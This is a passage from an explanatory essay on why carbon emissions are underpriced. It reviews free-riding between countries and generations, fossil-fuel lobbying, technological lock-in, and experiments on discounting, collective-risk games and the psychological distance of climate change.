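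The European Union's border charge, a milder measure, taxes certain imports according to the carbon dioxide released in making them. Nordhaus found that such charges do little to make countries join, because most emissions come from producing things that are not traded. The United States, for example, exports less than 1 per cent of its electricity. The ozone treaty, which restricts trade with non-members, is a more encouraging precedent.

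### The bargain that later people cannot make

Even a single world government would underprice the harm if it answered only to people now alive. People who live beside a smoky factory can vote for a clean-air law, sue the owner, boycott the product or offer the owner money to stop, but someone born in 2070 can do none of this today. Nordhaus calls the result "temporal free-riding", since people now alive benefit from the fuel and later people suffer the harm.

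The effects of the two kinds of free-riding multiply. If people now living will bear $8 of the $20 of damage that falls on their country, and care about nobody else, the price that best serves their own interests is $8, even if they are perfectly patient about their own old age. Most people care about their children and grandchildren, which raises the price, but how much it does so is an empirical question.

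The Oxford political scientist Thomas Hale gives a general account of such problems in *Long Problems* (2024). According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review's summary, Hale identifies three difficulties. The costs of acting early are certain while the benefits are not. The people who would benefit have no voice, so Hale calls their interests "shadow interests". And institutions set up today may stop being useful as the problem changes. Hale also argues that waiting makes prevention harder, because governments busy with floods and fires have less attention for preventing later ones. He proposes something like a ministry for the future, shielded from short-term pressures, but concedes that it might come to defend its own interests.

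Some economists and philosophers, among them Duncan Foley and John Broome, think the missing bargain can be made through public debt. They argue that later generations should pay because they will probably be richer. If cutting emissions costs $100 today and prevents $500 of damage in 50 years, the government can borrow the $100 and compensate everyone who bears the cost. At 2 per cent interest, the debt grows to about $269. People in 50 years repay it, avoid the $500 of damage and come out $231 ahead, while people today lose nothing, so the plan doesn't depend on anyone's generosity.

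The scheme needs governments to keep a promise for half a century, and no government can bind its successors. A later government might refuse to repay, and lenders will charge more interest if they suspect this. Or it might keep the debt but scrap the climate policy and burn the fuel its predecessors left in the ground. Today's government might also borrow the money and spend it on something else, leaving later generations with both the debt and the warming.

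Borrowing doesn't solve the problem between countries either. If one country acts alone, its descendants repay $269 but avoid only $50 of damage, because they get a tenth of the benefit. The bargain between generations therefore depends on countries agreeing to act together.

*The Enduring Credibility Challenge of Long-Term Global Environmental Policy* (Sprinz and Tørstad, 2026) reviews 72 articles published since 2009 and finds that the problem of binding later governments is still unsolved. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that a plan that is best today stops being best when the time comes to carry it out. Many governments have dealt with it in controlling inflation by letting an independent central bank set interest rates. They have delegated much less power over climate policy, and even the European Union has no independent climate regulator.

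Doubt about future policy also changes what firms do now. If a power company expects the government to weaken its climate policy, it builds the coal plant, which then gives the next government a reason to weaken the policy. Fuel producers who expect a future carbon tax may hurry to sell before it starts, an effect economists call the Green Paradox. Sprinz and Tørstad report that limited capacity and high extraction costs often reduce this effect.

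One partial answer is to give many voters a stake in the policy. Dutch households with solar panels could offset the power they generated in summer against the power they used in winter. So many had bought panels that parliament at first kept the arrangement when the government tried to phase it out, but in late 2024 a new parliament voted to end it from 2027. Sprinz and Tørstad conclude that nobody has yet found general rules for compensation that voters will accept, that governments can afford for decades and that will survive a change of government.

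### Concentrated costs and spread-out benefits

The argument so far treats each country as a single decision-maker that knows its own interest. The American economist Mancur Olson gave a reason to doubt this in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), arguing that small groups with a lot at stake organise easily, while large groups whose members each have a little at stake do not.

Suppose a carbon price costs one coal company $100 million a year and saves 50 million people $3 each. The country gains $50 million overall. The company can sensibly spend tens of millions on lobbyists to stop the policy, but hardly anyone will give up an evening to defend $3. People abroad and in later generations who would also gain cannot organise. The price could then fall below even the $20 that is in the country's own interest.

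*Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (Colgan, Green and Hale, 2021) centres on this conflict. Owners of assets that cause warming, such as oil fields and coal plants, oppose owners of assets that warming threatens, such as coastal houses and fisheries. Assets include skills, so a miner belongs to the first group. Ordinary politics settles who gets how much, but this contest could wipe out one side's wealth, so those at risk fight harder. As either side's assets lose value, that side has less money and influence to fight with.

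Colgan and colleagues cite an estimate that the five largest private oil companies spend more than $200 million a year on climate lobbying. They also note that Saudi Arabia has tried to undermine the scientific report behind the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C. Saudi Arabia's government was trying to stop any country from cutting emissions, whereas a free-rider would welcome cuts by others.

The line between the two sides isn't always clear. Sprinz and Tørstad describe research finding that, in the United States, firms outside the highest-emitting industries did most of the lobbying against climate policy, because their suppliers or customers depended on fossil fuels. Other firms lobby for costly rules when they expect the rules to hurt their competitors more.

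### Is it free-riding or domestic conflict?

Aklin and Mildenberger (2020) argued in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* that researchers had put far too much weight on free-riding. They reviewed data, archives and interviews and found that governments adopt climate policies regardless of what other countries do, and with or without a treaty that deals with free-riding. They also argued that much of the evidence usually offered for free-riding fits domestic conflict equally well. Hale (2018), in *Catalytic cooperation*, had already challenged the usual picture of climate policy as a tragedy of the commons.

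Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023) replied in a *Comment* that these findings are not evidence against free-riding, because the standard models do not predict that governments will copy each other or that they will do nothing without a treaty. The ten-country example supports their argument. Each government's best price is $20 whether the others charge $200 or nothing, so free-riding governments would still adopt modest climate policies on their own, without adjusting them to their neighbours' policies.

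Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) replied with *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*. Kennard and Schnakenberg are right about the models, but their defence leaves a theory that is hard to test because it fits both action and inaction. Showing that a government's behaviour is consistent with free-riding then does little to show that free-riding caused it.

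*Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking* (Melnick 2025) found that countries' climate efforts tend to rise together, which is surprising if each country would rather leave the work to others. In the paper's model, governments still have a reason to free-ride, but they also learn from other countries' policies whether a shift to clean energy pays.

Free-riding between countries and the influence of fuel companies both seem necessary to explain the size of the underpricing. Even without that influence, a government that served only its own citizens would charge far less than $200. If countries negotiated a treaty to end free-riding, the companies would still fight it in every parliament that had to ratify it.

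### How delay makes the change more expensive

An energy system also resists change even when nobody is lobbying for it. Coal plants, pipelines, petrol stations and trained mechanics already exist, so a new technology has to compete with equipment and skills that people have already paid for. This is called lock-in, and *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) models how research strengthens it.

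In their model, firms can produce with a dirty input, such as coal power, or a clean one, such as solar power, and scientists choose which of the two to improve. An improvement earns more if the input sells for a higher price, is more widely used or already has better technology. The clean input starts out less advanced, so it costs more to make and has a smaller market. When buyers can easily switch between the two, the dirty input's larger market and better technology outweigh the clean input's higher price, so scientists work on the dirty input. As it improves, its market grows, and working on it becomes even more profitable.

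Climate harm can go unpriced even if no one is impatient. A country that cuts its emissions receives little of the benefit. Similarly, a scientist who improves solar panels makes the next scientist's work on them more valuable but receives none of that gain.

A government can break the cycle by taxing the dirty input and subsidising clean research. Once clean technology has caught up, scientists work on it because it is profitable, and the subsidy can end. Acemoglu and colleagues find that the best policy uses both the tax and the subsidy, because pollution and the direction of research are separate problems. A carbon tax used alone would also have to redirect research, so it would need to be higher than the pollution justifies.

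Suppose dirty technology is twice as productive as clean, and research improves whichever one scientists work on by 2 per cent a year. If all research moves to clean technology now, it catches up in about 35 years. If research stays on dirty technology for ten more years first, the gap widens to about 2.4 times, and catching up then takes another 45 years. A ten-year delay therefore postpones the catch-up by 20 years. Growth is slow during this period because nobody is improving the dirty technology, which still produces most of the output.

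A temporary policy is enough only if clean and dirty inputs are close substitutes. Solar and coal power are, at least while the sun shines, but clean and dirty fuels for long flights are less so. With poorer substitutes, the government has to keep intervening. In the model in the 2009 version of the paper, Acemoglu and colleagues also found that, with close enough substitutes, rules in rich countries alone might prevent a disaster, because clean technology would become good enough for poor countries to adopt without rules of their own. If so, a country that acts early also helps other countries cut their emissions, and the ten-country example understates what one country can achieve.

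Lock-in also adds to the political conflict, because each new coal plant brings owners and workers who will oppose a carbon price, while each solar farm brings some who will support one.

### Telling the explanations apart

All these accounts predict a low carbon price, so the low price does not favor any one of them over the others. They differ in their other predictions.

| If this is the main cause | Then one would expect |
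|---|---|
| Impatience | People reject policies that pay off late, even when the benefit stays at home |
| Free-riding between countries | Governments deal with harms that stay at home, and large countries price carbon more than small ones |
| No bargain between generations | Governments act on harms that living voters will suffer, and voters accept climate policy more readily if later taxpayers pay |
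| Organised opposition | Countries with large fuel industries do least, whatever their size, and quick, local harms go unpriced too |
| Lock-in | Old fuels survive changes in price, and a temporary push towards clean ones has lasting effects |

Votes on carbon taxes can show whether people reject them because of their own bills, distrust of the government, or too little action by other countries. Company documents can show whether fuel firms tried to block cuts abroad as well as at home, which a free-rider would have no reason to do. The most useful comparison is with older pollutants. If governments also left quick, local harms such as coal smoke unpriced for generations, then the delay before climate harm and its spread across borders can't be the whole reason they have left carbon dioxide unpriced.

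## Experiments on choices between sooner and later

If impatience explains why climate harm goes unpriced, people should turn down delayed benefits even when those benefits are certain and would go to them. Votes and market choices rarely test this, because delayed benefits are usually uncertain too and often go to someone else. In an experiment, a researcher can change the delay and try to hold the certainty and the recipient fixed.

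### A ladder of choices

Researchers usually measure a person's discount rate with a series of choices between money now and money later. In *Discounting Future Green* (2009), the Columbia University psychologists Hardisty and Weber asked people to imagine that they had won $250 in a lottery. People chose ten times between taking the $250 at once and taking a different sum in a year, which ranged from $230 to $410 in steps of $20. Someone who waits for $350 but not for $330 values about $340 in a year the same as $250 now, a discount rate of about 36 per cent.

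*How to measure discount rates?*, a comparison of three methods, reports that the size and order of the options on the ladder affect people's answers. But people understand choosing between sums more easily than naming a later sum that would match the sooner one, and their choices better predict real behaviour such as smoking. Hardisty and Weber encountered the ordering problem themselves. The average rate for the $250 prize was 35 per cent in one study and 58 per cent in another, which used different people and reversed the order of the ladder.

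A constant discount rate takes off the same share every year. Most people do something else: they mark a sum down steeply for the first delay and more gently for each year after that. Psychologists describe the pattern with a hyperbolic formula,

present value = A ÷ (1 + kD)

where A is the future amount, D is the delay in years and k measures the person's impatience. If k is zero, the future counts as much as the present. With k at 0.35, the average for the lottery prize in Hardisty and Weber's first study, the formula gives these values.

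| Delay | Sum that matches $250 today | Constant yearly rate with the same effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $337.50 | 35% |
| 10 years | $1,125 | 16% |
| 50 years | $4,625 | 6.0% |
| 100 years | $9,000 | 3.6% |

People who discount along this curve change their minds as time passes. Offered $250 now or $300 in a year, they take the $250, because $300 a year away is worth only about $222 to them. Offered $250 in ten years or $300 in eleven, they choose the $300, because it is worth about $62 to them today and the $250 about $56. If they can choose again ten years later, they take the $250, a reversal known as present bias. A voter with this bias could sincerely support a carbon tax that starts in ten years and then oppose it when the time comes to pay.

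Some economists model present bias differently, as a single markdown on everything that isn't immediate, followed by a constant discount rate. The markdown is the same for harms in 2060 and 2090. In this version, present bias makes people put off paying, but it does little to make them care less about 2090 than about 2060.

The lower rows of the table are extrapolation, since the longest delay Hardisty and Weber tried was ten years. Over a century, the choice of curve matters a great deal. At a constant discount rate of 35 per cent a year, $1 million of damage in 100 years counts as a tiny fraction of a cent today. On the hyperbolic curve it counts as about $28,000, more than at the 5.5 per cent rate Nordhaus used in 2007. So even steep discounting measured over a year is very weak evidence of how people weigh the year 2126.

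### Money, air and health

Hardisty and Weber tested whether people discount the environment as they discount money. In their first study, with 65 people, some imagined that the county would cut factory emissions for a three-week trial, either now or in a year. They chose between, for example, 21 days of cleaner air now and 35 days in a year. Others chose between better public transport now and later. The study also included matching losses: a parking fine, dirtier air and a rubbish strike.

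The second study recruited 167 people from the ten American postal districts with the worst air, explained the official air quality index, and added choices about illness. It excluded people who rushed, answered carelessly or did not finish, and the average answers come from the remaining 118.

| Outcome today | Outcome in a year that feels equal | Yearly markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Winning $250 | Winning $395 | 58% |
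| Air better by 40 index points | Air better by 58 points | 45% |
| 12 weeks of better health | 21.2 weeks of better health | 77% |
| Losing $250 | Losing $267.50 | 7% |
| Air worse by 40 index points | Air worse by 45.2 points | 13% |
| 12 weeks of worse health | 11.9 weeks of worse health | −1% |

Gains lose value with delay much faster than losses do, which psychologists call the sign effect. It held in all three of Hardisty and Weber's studies. In the second study, between a quarter and two fifths of people preferred to take a loss now rather than later, or did not mind when it came. Many people seem to want to get unpleasant things over with.

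The sign effect, the tendency to discount losses less than gains, matters for climate because most estimates of personal discount rates come from gains, and warming brings losses. Someone who demands $395 next year in place of $250 today may still prefer paying a $250 fine now to paying $280 next year. An economist who applies the gain rate to floods will underestimate how much people care about future damage. But the loss rates of 7 and 13 per cent are still well above the 2 per cent that the EPA used in 2023. The experiments also asked people when they would rather pay a bill of their own, whereas a carbon price makes one person pay now to spare another a later cost.

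People discounted money and air quality at similar rates. The first study was too small to rule out a moderate gap, so Hardisty and Weber added health to the second. That study found differences between health and the other two, so it could probably have detected a large difference between money and air. People who were impatient for money also tended to be impatient for clean air. But how steeply people discounted a gain barely predicted how steeply they discounted a loss of the same kind.

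In a third study, 146 people considered $9 a day for 28 days, to match the daily benefit of clean air. Half faced a delay of one year and half a delay of ten. On average, 28 days of dirty air now felt as bad as 34 days one year later or 58 days ten years later. The annual discount rate was therefore 21 per cent over one year but only about 7.6 per cent over ten, a decline that the hyperbolic formula predicts.

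Hardisty and Weber also asked participants what they had been thinking. A fifth mentioned interest or investment when they chose about money, but nobody did when they chose about air. Economists who favour discounting at market interest rates argue that people discount because they could invest instead. People who discounted clean air at a similar rate to money evidently had another reason, perhaps impatience or doubt that the cleaner air would come.

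The prizes and fines were imaginary. Hardisty and Weber cite earlier comparisons that found no difference between real and imaginary money when the sums were equal. A larger weakness is that they had to make the environment resemble money to compare the two. Their scenarios covered a few weeks, affected the person choosing and left no lasting damage. They concede that real environmental harm differs in all of these ways.

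### Nature that grows scarcer

Economic growth may leave people with many more goods and somewhat less nature, so losing a forest in 2100 could matter more than losing the same forest today. Some economists therefore want separate discount rates for goods and for nature. In *An experimental test of dual discounting for consumption and the environment*, Disque, Drupp and Groom (2026) estimated both rates by asking 441 students in Hamburg, Bremen and Exeter to act as public planners.

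Each student chose between public projects that paid off now and others that paid off later. Some projects provided ordinary goods, and others provided forests or clean air. In some rounds the students learned that goods, nature or both would grow or shrink, and Disque and colleagues worked out how much that news shifted the implied rate. All rates are in per cent a year:

rate for goods = 3.84 + 1.14 × growth of goods + 0.17 × growth of nature

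rate for nature = 3.84 + 0.84 × growth of nature + 0.34 × growth of goods

This is the Ramsey rule with an extra term in each line. The extra term accounts for the possibility that people value nature less when they have more goods, which happens if goods can partly replace nature. The estimates suggest that goods can replace nature, but only weakly.

If goods grow by 1.82 per cent a year and nature shrinks by 0.135 per cent, the formulas give discount rates of about 5.9 per cent for goods and 4.35 per cent for nature. Over a century, the 1.55-point gap makes a lost forest count more than four times as much as lost goods that have the same value today. When neither grows nor shrinks, Disque and colleagues use 3.84 per cent for both, so their approach does not really conflict with Hardisty and Weber, whose scenarios did not have money or air becoming scarcer.

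That 3.84 per cent is hard to reconcile with the philosophers' case for zero. Even when choosing for society, the students discounted the future at nearly twice the 2 per cent that the median expert recommends for the whole discount rate. They also reacted more strongly to news of decline than to news of growth. Disque and colleagues calculate that allowing for this reaction, which standard formulas leave out, lowers both rates. Since all the choices were hypothetical and all the planners were students, the gap between the two rates is probably more reliable than their level.

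In *Effort and time costs influence motivational asymmetries in self-benefitting vs pro-environmental decisions*, Todorova, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used real rewards instead. In a Vienna laboratory, they offered 74 young adults one credit for doing nothing, or two to ten credits for either squeezing a grip at 40 to 80 per cent of full strength or waiting 3 to 27 seconds. In half the rounds the credits became money for the participant, and in the other half they became a donation to a programme that cuts carbon dioxide.

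People were clearly less willing to squeeze for the climate than for themselves. The difference was weaker for waiting, where it appeared only when the reward was large, and people did not discount climate rewards significantly more steeply over time. About 40 per cent chose to wait almost every time, so the waits may have been too short to reveal much. People who put up with more for the climate were also more supportive of climate policies with a stated cost, but participants' beliefs about climate change did not predict how they behaved in the task. Sitting through a 27-second wait is more like taking the train instead of the plane than paying for a benefit in 2080.

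### When a policy pays off

Voters judge benefits to society as well as to themselves, and they judge promises that a later government must keep. In *Does Timing Matter?*, an early version of an article published in 2012, the political scientists Jacobs and Matthews (2008) tested how much the timing of such benefits matters to voters. They gave a representative sample of Americans a short brief on the finances of Social Security, the public pension system. The brief described a reform that would impose immediate costs on many people, and the date given for the benefits varied from reader to reader.

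Support fell as the benefits moved further into the future. Jacobs and Matthews considered three explanations: people may be impatient, pay less attention to distant events, or doubt that the benefits will come. Doubt mattered most. People who trusted the government to use resources wisely showed no detectable time discount, while the support of those who did not depended strongly on when the benefits would arrive.

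Doubt that a future benefit will arrive can look exactly like impatience. A voter might care as much about 2066 as about 2026 but think that each year brings a 3 per cent chance of some government breaking its promise. The chance that a benefit promised for 2066 arrives is then 0.97 to the power of 40, or about 30 per cent. Discounting the benefit at 3 per cent a year would give it almost the same weight, so a researcher who saw only the voter's choices could not tell doubt from impatience.

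Jacobs and Matthews could assign the dates at random, but they could not randomly assign people's trust in government. People who trust the government may differ in other ways that make them more patient, so the result is strong evidence, though not proof, that doubt about government plays a role. The effects of timing and trust were also largest when the brief prompted people to think about what the reform would cost them personally in the short term. Drivers paying a carbon tax on petrol would notice that cost without a prompt.

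People might also prefer early benefits because they expect to be dead before the late ones arrive. Barnfield (2024) tested this in *Policy discounting across and beyond the lifespan* with 2,405 Britons in three age groups of about 800. In this conjoint experiment, each person chose between policies for saving British lives in eight pairs, with the total cost, policy area, number of lives saved and date of the benefit varied at random. Half the sample read the date as a number of years, and the other half read that the benefit would come within their lifetime, after it or long after it.

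People were 8 percentage points less likely to choose a policy that paid off shortly after their death, and 14 points less likely to choose one that paid off long after it, than one that paid off within their lifetime. But support did not drop sharply at the end of life. The table covers the half of participants who saw the delay given as a number of years. It compares the increase in delay that crosses each age group's expected lifespan with a later increase, which falls entirely after that lifespan for the two older groups and almost entirely after it for the youngest.

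| Age | Step that crosses the expected end of life | Fall in the chance of choosing the policy | Fall from 65 to 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | 50 to 65 years | 4 points (2.7 per decade) | 12 points (3.4 per decade) |
| 35–54 | 30 to 50 years | 7 points (3.5 per decade) | 10 points (2.9 per decade) |
| 55 and over | 10 to 30 years | 10 points (5 per decade) | 8 points (2.3 per decade) |

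The oldest group does show its steepest fall around the time its members are likely to die. But the next drop, from 30 to 50 years, is nearly as large, at 9 points, although few of them expect to live to either date. Parents and people without children gave much the same answers, as did people on the left and right. Even people who strongly agreed that everyone's welfare matters equally, however distant, preferred the earlier date.

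People much preferred saving 100,000 lives in the far future to saving 500 within their lifetime. Barnfield takes this as a sign that voters will accept a long wait for a large benefit, and in principle they will. But they may still discount the future heavily. Someone who discounts at 5 per cent a year, close to Nordhaus's rate, would make the same choice, because 100,000 lives a century from now would count as about 760 today.

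Experiments in other countries have produced similar results. In Finland, Christensen and Rapeli found in 2021 that people preferred a policy that brings benefits within two years to one that takes 20 to 30. In Japan the same year, Sparkman, Lee and Macdonald found that support fell at a roughly steady rate as the delay grew to 50 years. Barnfield, who reports both findings, copied much of the Japanese design but tested delays of up to 100 years, and the decline did not level off. In the Finnish and American experiments, older people were no more impatient than younger ones, which is also evidence against the idea that voters discount whatever they will not live to see.

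Barnfield suspects, like Jacobs and Matthews, that people discount distant benefits mainly because they doubt the benefits will come, but the British experiment did not vary how certain the benefits were. It also asked for almost no sacrifice, since even the costliest policy, at £500 million, comes to about £7 per person, and the benefit was lives saved, which few people like to trade away. A carbon tax takes a visible sum from each household every month in return for slightly less damage of many kinds. Since Americans cared more about timing when they thought of their own costs, Barnfield's figures probably understate how much delayed benefits would reduce support for a climate tax.

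### Games with a shared loss

A voter who wants a benefit may still hope that other people will pay for it. Researchers study this problem together with delay by giving groups of people real money to use in games. The German biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues designed the best-known of these games in 2008, and two later papers, *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* and *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, describe it.

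Six players receive €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, and everyone sees what the others gave. If the fund reaches €120, an average of €20 per player, the players keep whatever they have left and the researchers spend the fund on a newspaper advertisement about the climate. If the fund falls short, the players lose their remaining money with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the group.

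| Chance of losing everything | Average payout if nobody gives | Payout if everyone gives €20 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 |

Players gave more when the risk of losing their remaining money was higher. Even at 90 per cent, when giving was clearly better for the group, only about half the groups reached €120. Most of the others fell just short, which is the worst way to fail because players lose what they gave and probably the rest too. The loss came straight after the last round, so these failures show how hard it is to coordinate even among people who have no reason to be impatient.

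Milinski later returned to the game with Stefania Innocenti of the University of Oxford to test whether suffering damage before the end would make groups act. Some groups faced costly simulated weather disasters during the game unless they had already given enough. *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders* reports that many of these groups suffered losses but reached the final target no more often than groups without disasters.

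*Delayed gratification hurts climate change cooperation* (Jacquet, 2013) describes a version of the game with delayed rewards, which Jennifer Jacquet, an environmental scientist at New York University, worked on with Milinski and others. Six players again had €40 each and a target of €120. Each successful group earned another €45 per member. Some groups would receive the money the next day and others after seven weeks. For the remaining groups, the researchers would spend it on planting oak trees, which would help the climate decades later and bring the players nothing.

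Kölle and Lauer (2018) report in *Cooperation, Discounting, and the Effects of Delayed Costs and Benefits* that cooperation was 23 per cent lower when payment came after seven weeks than when it came the next day. In the oak tree version, all 11 groups failed, although one collected €116. This result attracted headlines about human selfishness, but the game cannot separate impatience from a preference for one's own money, because the trees changed both when the benefit arrived and who received it. Many players did give at first, even though they had nothing to gain, were anonymous, and could not be rewarded or punished.

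Kölle and Lauer, economists at the University of Cologne, ran an experiment in which the players themselves received the benefits and only the payment dates varied. Each player could keep a sum of money or put it into a pool that paid every member a share. The money players kept and the money from the pool arrived either the next day or in 12 months.

| Money the player keeps | Money from the pool | Effect on contributions |
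|---|---|---|
| Next day | Next day | Comparison group |
| Next day | In 12 months | Down about 50% |
| In 12 months | Next day | Up about 70% |
| In 12 months | In 12 months | No significant change |

Impatient players reacted most to the timing, but impatience explained only part of the fall in contributions. When the benefits came late, players expected others to give less and became less willing to match what others gave. A patient player may therefore hold back because the others seem impatient. To restore contributions to their earlier level, Kölle and Lauer had to raise the return from the pool by 92 per cent, so a benefit a year away counted for about half as much as one the next day. They estimate that people choosing on their own usually discount later benefits by about 30 per cent.

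In another experiment that Kölle and Lauer cite, Deck and Jahedi delayed the benefits of cooperation by two weeks, and the share of people who cooperated fell from 63 to 45 per cent. In *Climate Change Risk, and Human Behavior*, Dhami, Hajimoladarvish and Mamidi (2023) asked people to pay into a green fund that lowered the chance of a climate catastrophe. Present bias and loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more than a gain of the same size, both reduced what people paid. Some participants also wanted a way to commit in advance, as one would expect from people who know they will be tempted later.

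Delaying the cost is the cheapest remedy in these games, and governments use it when they announce a tax that starts after the next election. But people who agreed to the tax when it was ten years off may change their minds when it comes due, as with the $250 and $300 prizes. Players in the laboratory could not take their contributions back.

### A vote that binds everyone

*Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in which later players could not repay earlier ones. Each "generation" of five players shared a pool of 100 units. Each player could take up to 20, which is what a selfish player would do. If together they took 50 or fewer, the pool refilled for five new players. If they took more, it stayed empty and every later generation got nothing. After each generation there was an 80 per cent chance that another would follow.

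About 68 per cent of players took 10 units or fewer, which was a fair share or less. Even so, in most groups a minority emptied the pool. Of the 18 pools that went on to a second generation, only 4 were still full. Two were full for the third generation and none for the fourth.

Groups can fail even when most players hold back, because one player taking more than 10 units is enough to ruin the pool. If each player independently has a 68 per cent chance of taking 10 units and otherwise takes more, all five hold back in only about 15 per cent of groups (0.68⁵).

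Hauser and colleagues then let each generation vote. Each of the five players proposed an amount, and everyone had to take the median, or middle, proposal, so three restrained players could overrule two greedy ones. With 68 per cent of players restrained, about 81 per cent of groups would have a restrained majority. The vote also raised the share of restrained players to 88 per cent, probably because nobody had to fear being the only one to hold back. At that share, about 99 per cent of groups would have a restrained majority. In the experiment, all 20 pools survived to the end.

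Voting still worked fairly well when Hauser and colleagues made restraint require a larger sacrifice. Each 10-unit cut in the amount a generation could safely take lowered a pool's chance of survival by about 15 percentage points. Lowering the chance that there would be a next generation by 10 points reduced the pool's chance of survival by only about 5 points. The players reacted more to the size of their own sacrifice than to the likelihood that anyone would benefit from it.

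In a further version, the vote bound only three of the five players, and the other two took what they liked. When Hauser and colleagues simulated long runs from the players' decisions, 84 per cent of pools survived 15 generations under the full vote and 1.5 per cent under the partial one. They compare the partial vote to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty that limited the emissions of only some countries. No vote binds all countries in the way a parliament can bind everyone in its own country.

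The players also knew exactly how much they could take, and no company with something to lose campaigned against a low limit. The game does show that a group can protect people who have no vote, provided that most members already want to and the few who don't cannot opt out.

### Speaking for people not yet born

Another remedy is future design, in which some people play the part of an imaginary future generation. The economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo and others developed the approach in Japan. Kuo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax*, review the trials and add a large one from Taiwan.

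In the first trial, by Kamijo and colleagues, groups of three had ten minutes to choose between an option that paid them more and one that left more for later groups. Among groups without a spokesman for the future, 28 per cent chose the sustainable option, compared with 60 per cent of groups with one. Later work on these discussions found that people held back for fear that their sacrifice would be wasted if the next generation did not continue it. This fear closely resembles the doubt that Jacobs and Matthews found among Americans who distrusted their government.

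Kuo and colleagues surveyed 950 people in Taiwan at the end of 2021. About half first imagined taking a time machine to 2050 and wrote down what they found there, including the scenery, the air and people's lives. They then imagined returning as representatives of future generations. Everyone compared four carbon taxes with having no carbon tax. Each tax would halve emissions from their 2005 level by 2050 and add 11,000 New Taiwan dollars a year to each person's electricity bill. Without a tax, emissions would rise by 41 per cent.

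The imaginary journey made people 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to prefer a carbon tax. But three of the four taxes required little sacrifice. They returned the money through tax cuts or rebates of up to NT$100,000 a person, and the survey described them as raising national income and the incomes of the poor. The fourth, which sent all the revenue to the treasury and lowered national income, comes closest to a payment now for a benefit later. Most people who had not made the journey preferred no tax to this one, but the journey raised support for it by about as much as for the others.

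About 62 per cent of the respondents doubted that the government would use the tax revenue effectively, which may explain why the treasury version did so badly.

The trial does not show whether the imagined journey itself caused the difference between the groups. Only the people who made the journey were told that they now represented future generations and that today's emissions would affect the climate, and some may have given the answer that seemed expected. No one in either group paid any tax, and everyone received the same NT$50 voucher whatever they chose.

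Trials elsewhere have had mixed results. In Bangladesh the method worked on villagers but had little effect on city dwellers. In another trial that Kuo and colleagues cite, imagining a future generation did not make people more willing to donate to organisations working on air pollution or climate change.

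## Polls and message trials: does climate change feel far away?

People in the experiments on delay learned what the benefit would be and when it would come. Few voters get such a clear account, and many psychologists have suspected that warming hardly registers with them. On this view, people neglect the harm because it does not feel real, regardless of how patient they are or how much they trust government. Psychologists use the term "psychological distance" for how far off something feels in time, place, social closeness or likelihood.

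### A threat that sets off no alarm

Elke Weber's *Experience-based and description-based perceptions of long-term risk* (2006) is an influential version of this account. Weber argues that people judge danger in two ways. One is quick, emotional and learned from experience, as when someone who has had food poisoning can no longer face the dish. The other is slow and relies on statistics and rules. When the two disagree, people usually follow the emotional one. Most people know warming mainly through statistics, and Weber argues that such a delayed and abstract risk "does not evoke strong visceral reactions".

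Weber and two colleagues had used decks of cards to show that people choose differently when they learn about a risk from experience. Every card in one deck paid $9. In the other, nine cards in ten paid $10 and the tenth paid nothing, so both decks paid $9 on average. When people saw pie charts of the two decks, 72 per cent chose the sure $9, but only 24 per cent did when they learned about the decks by drawing cards for as long as they liked. People who draw cards seldom get the one that pays nothing, and probably not recently, so it worries them less. By the same reasoning, a farmer with a run of good harvests will worry too little about the climate, and too much for a while after a disaster.

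The psychologist Daniel Gilbert made a similar case in *It's The End Of The World As We Know It* (2006), a newspaper essay that he reprinted on his blog. He argued that the brain responds to threats that come from an enemy, offend people's morals, are close at hand or arrive suddenly, and that warming has none of these features. For example, people worry more about anthrax, which kills almost nobody, than about influenza, which kills hundreds of thousands a year, because someone spreads anthrax on purpose. Gilbert wrote that people see warming as a threat "to our futures" and "not our afternoons".

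Distance might matter because, according to construal level theory, people picture near things in concrete detail and remote things in outline. Wang, Hurlstone and colleagues (2019) give the example of health in *Climate Change From a Distance*. Over the long term people think of exercising regularly, and over the short term of going for a run before work. Weber contrasts a hurricane due tomorrow, which is concrete and frightening, with coastal flooding in 30 years, which is abstract. Cutting emissions therefore means giving up things people can picture clearly for a benefit they picture only vaguely.

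If climate change feels far away to people, campaigners should show them the damage in their own town. The Australian Psychological Society recommends this, and researchers still repeat the premise. Bertoli, De Cesaris and colleagues (2025) write in *Cognition in Climate Change* that people often see climate change as far off in time and so feel less urgency.

### Most people say it has already begun

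Most people think climate change is happening now and nearby, according to a review by van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023), *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated*. The review used 27 polls from places including China, the United States, Britain, Australia and the European Union, according to *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'*, a UNSW article by the Australian psychologist Ben Newell. Even in 1997, almost half of Americans thought climate change had already begun.

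These majorities are not overwhelming. In its report on the review, the trade magazine Lab Manager puts the share who see climate change as happening now or soon at "over 50 percent", so a large minority may see it as remote. The review's polls also predate its publication in April 2023, and opinion may have changed since.

The polls also do not fully test Weber's argument, because a person can tell a pollster that warming is under way without feeling alarmed, just as people with a phobia of spiders can know that a spider is harmless and still run away. Polls that ask about worry test it better. The share of Australians who were "very concerned" about climate change rose from 24 per cent in 2018 to 42 per cent in 2022, which Newell thinks is almost certainly linked to the bushfires of 2019–20. This fits Weber's claim that experience frightens people more than statistics do. But Newell doubts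 that calling this change a fall in psychological distance explains anything.

### Messages that bring the harm closer

If feeling far from climate change holds people back, those who feel closer to it should do more about it, and making people feel closer should make them do more. Langlais, Mauduy and colleagues (2026), in *Does psychological distance to climate change affect climate action?*, pooled studies testing each prediction.

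| Kind of study | Studies | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys that measure distance and action | 40 | 36,305 | correlation of −0.24 |
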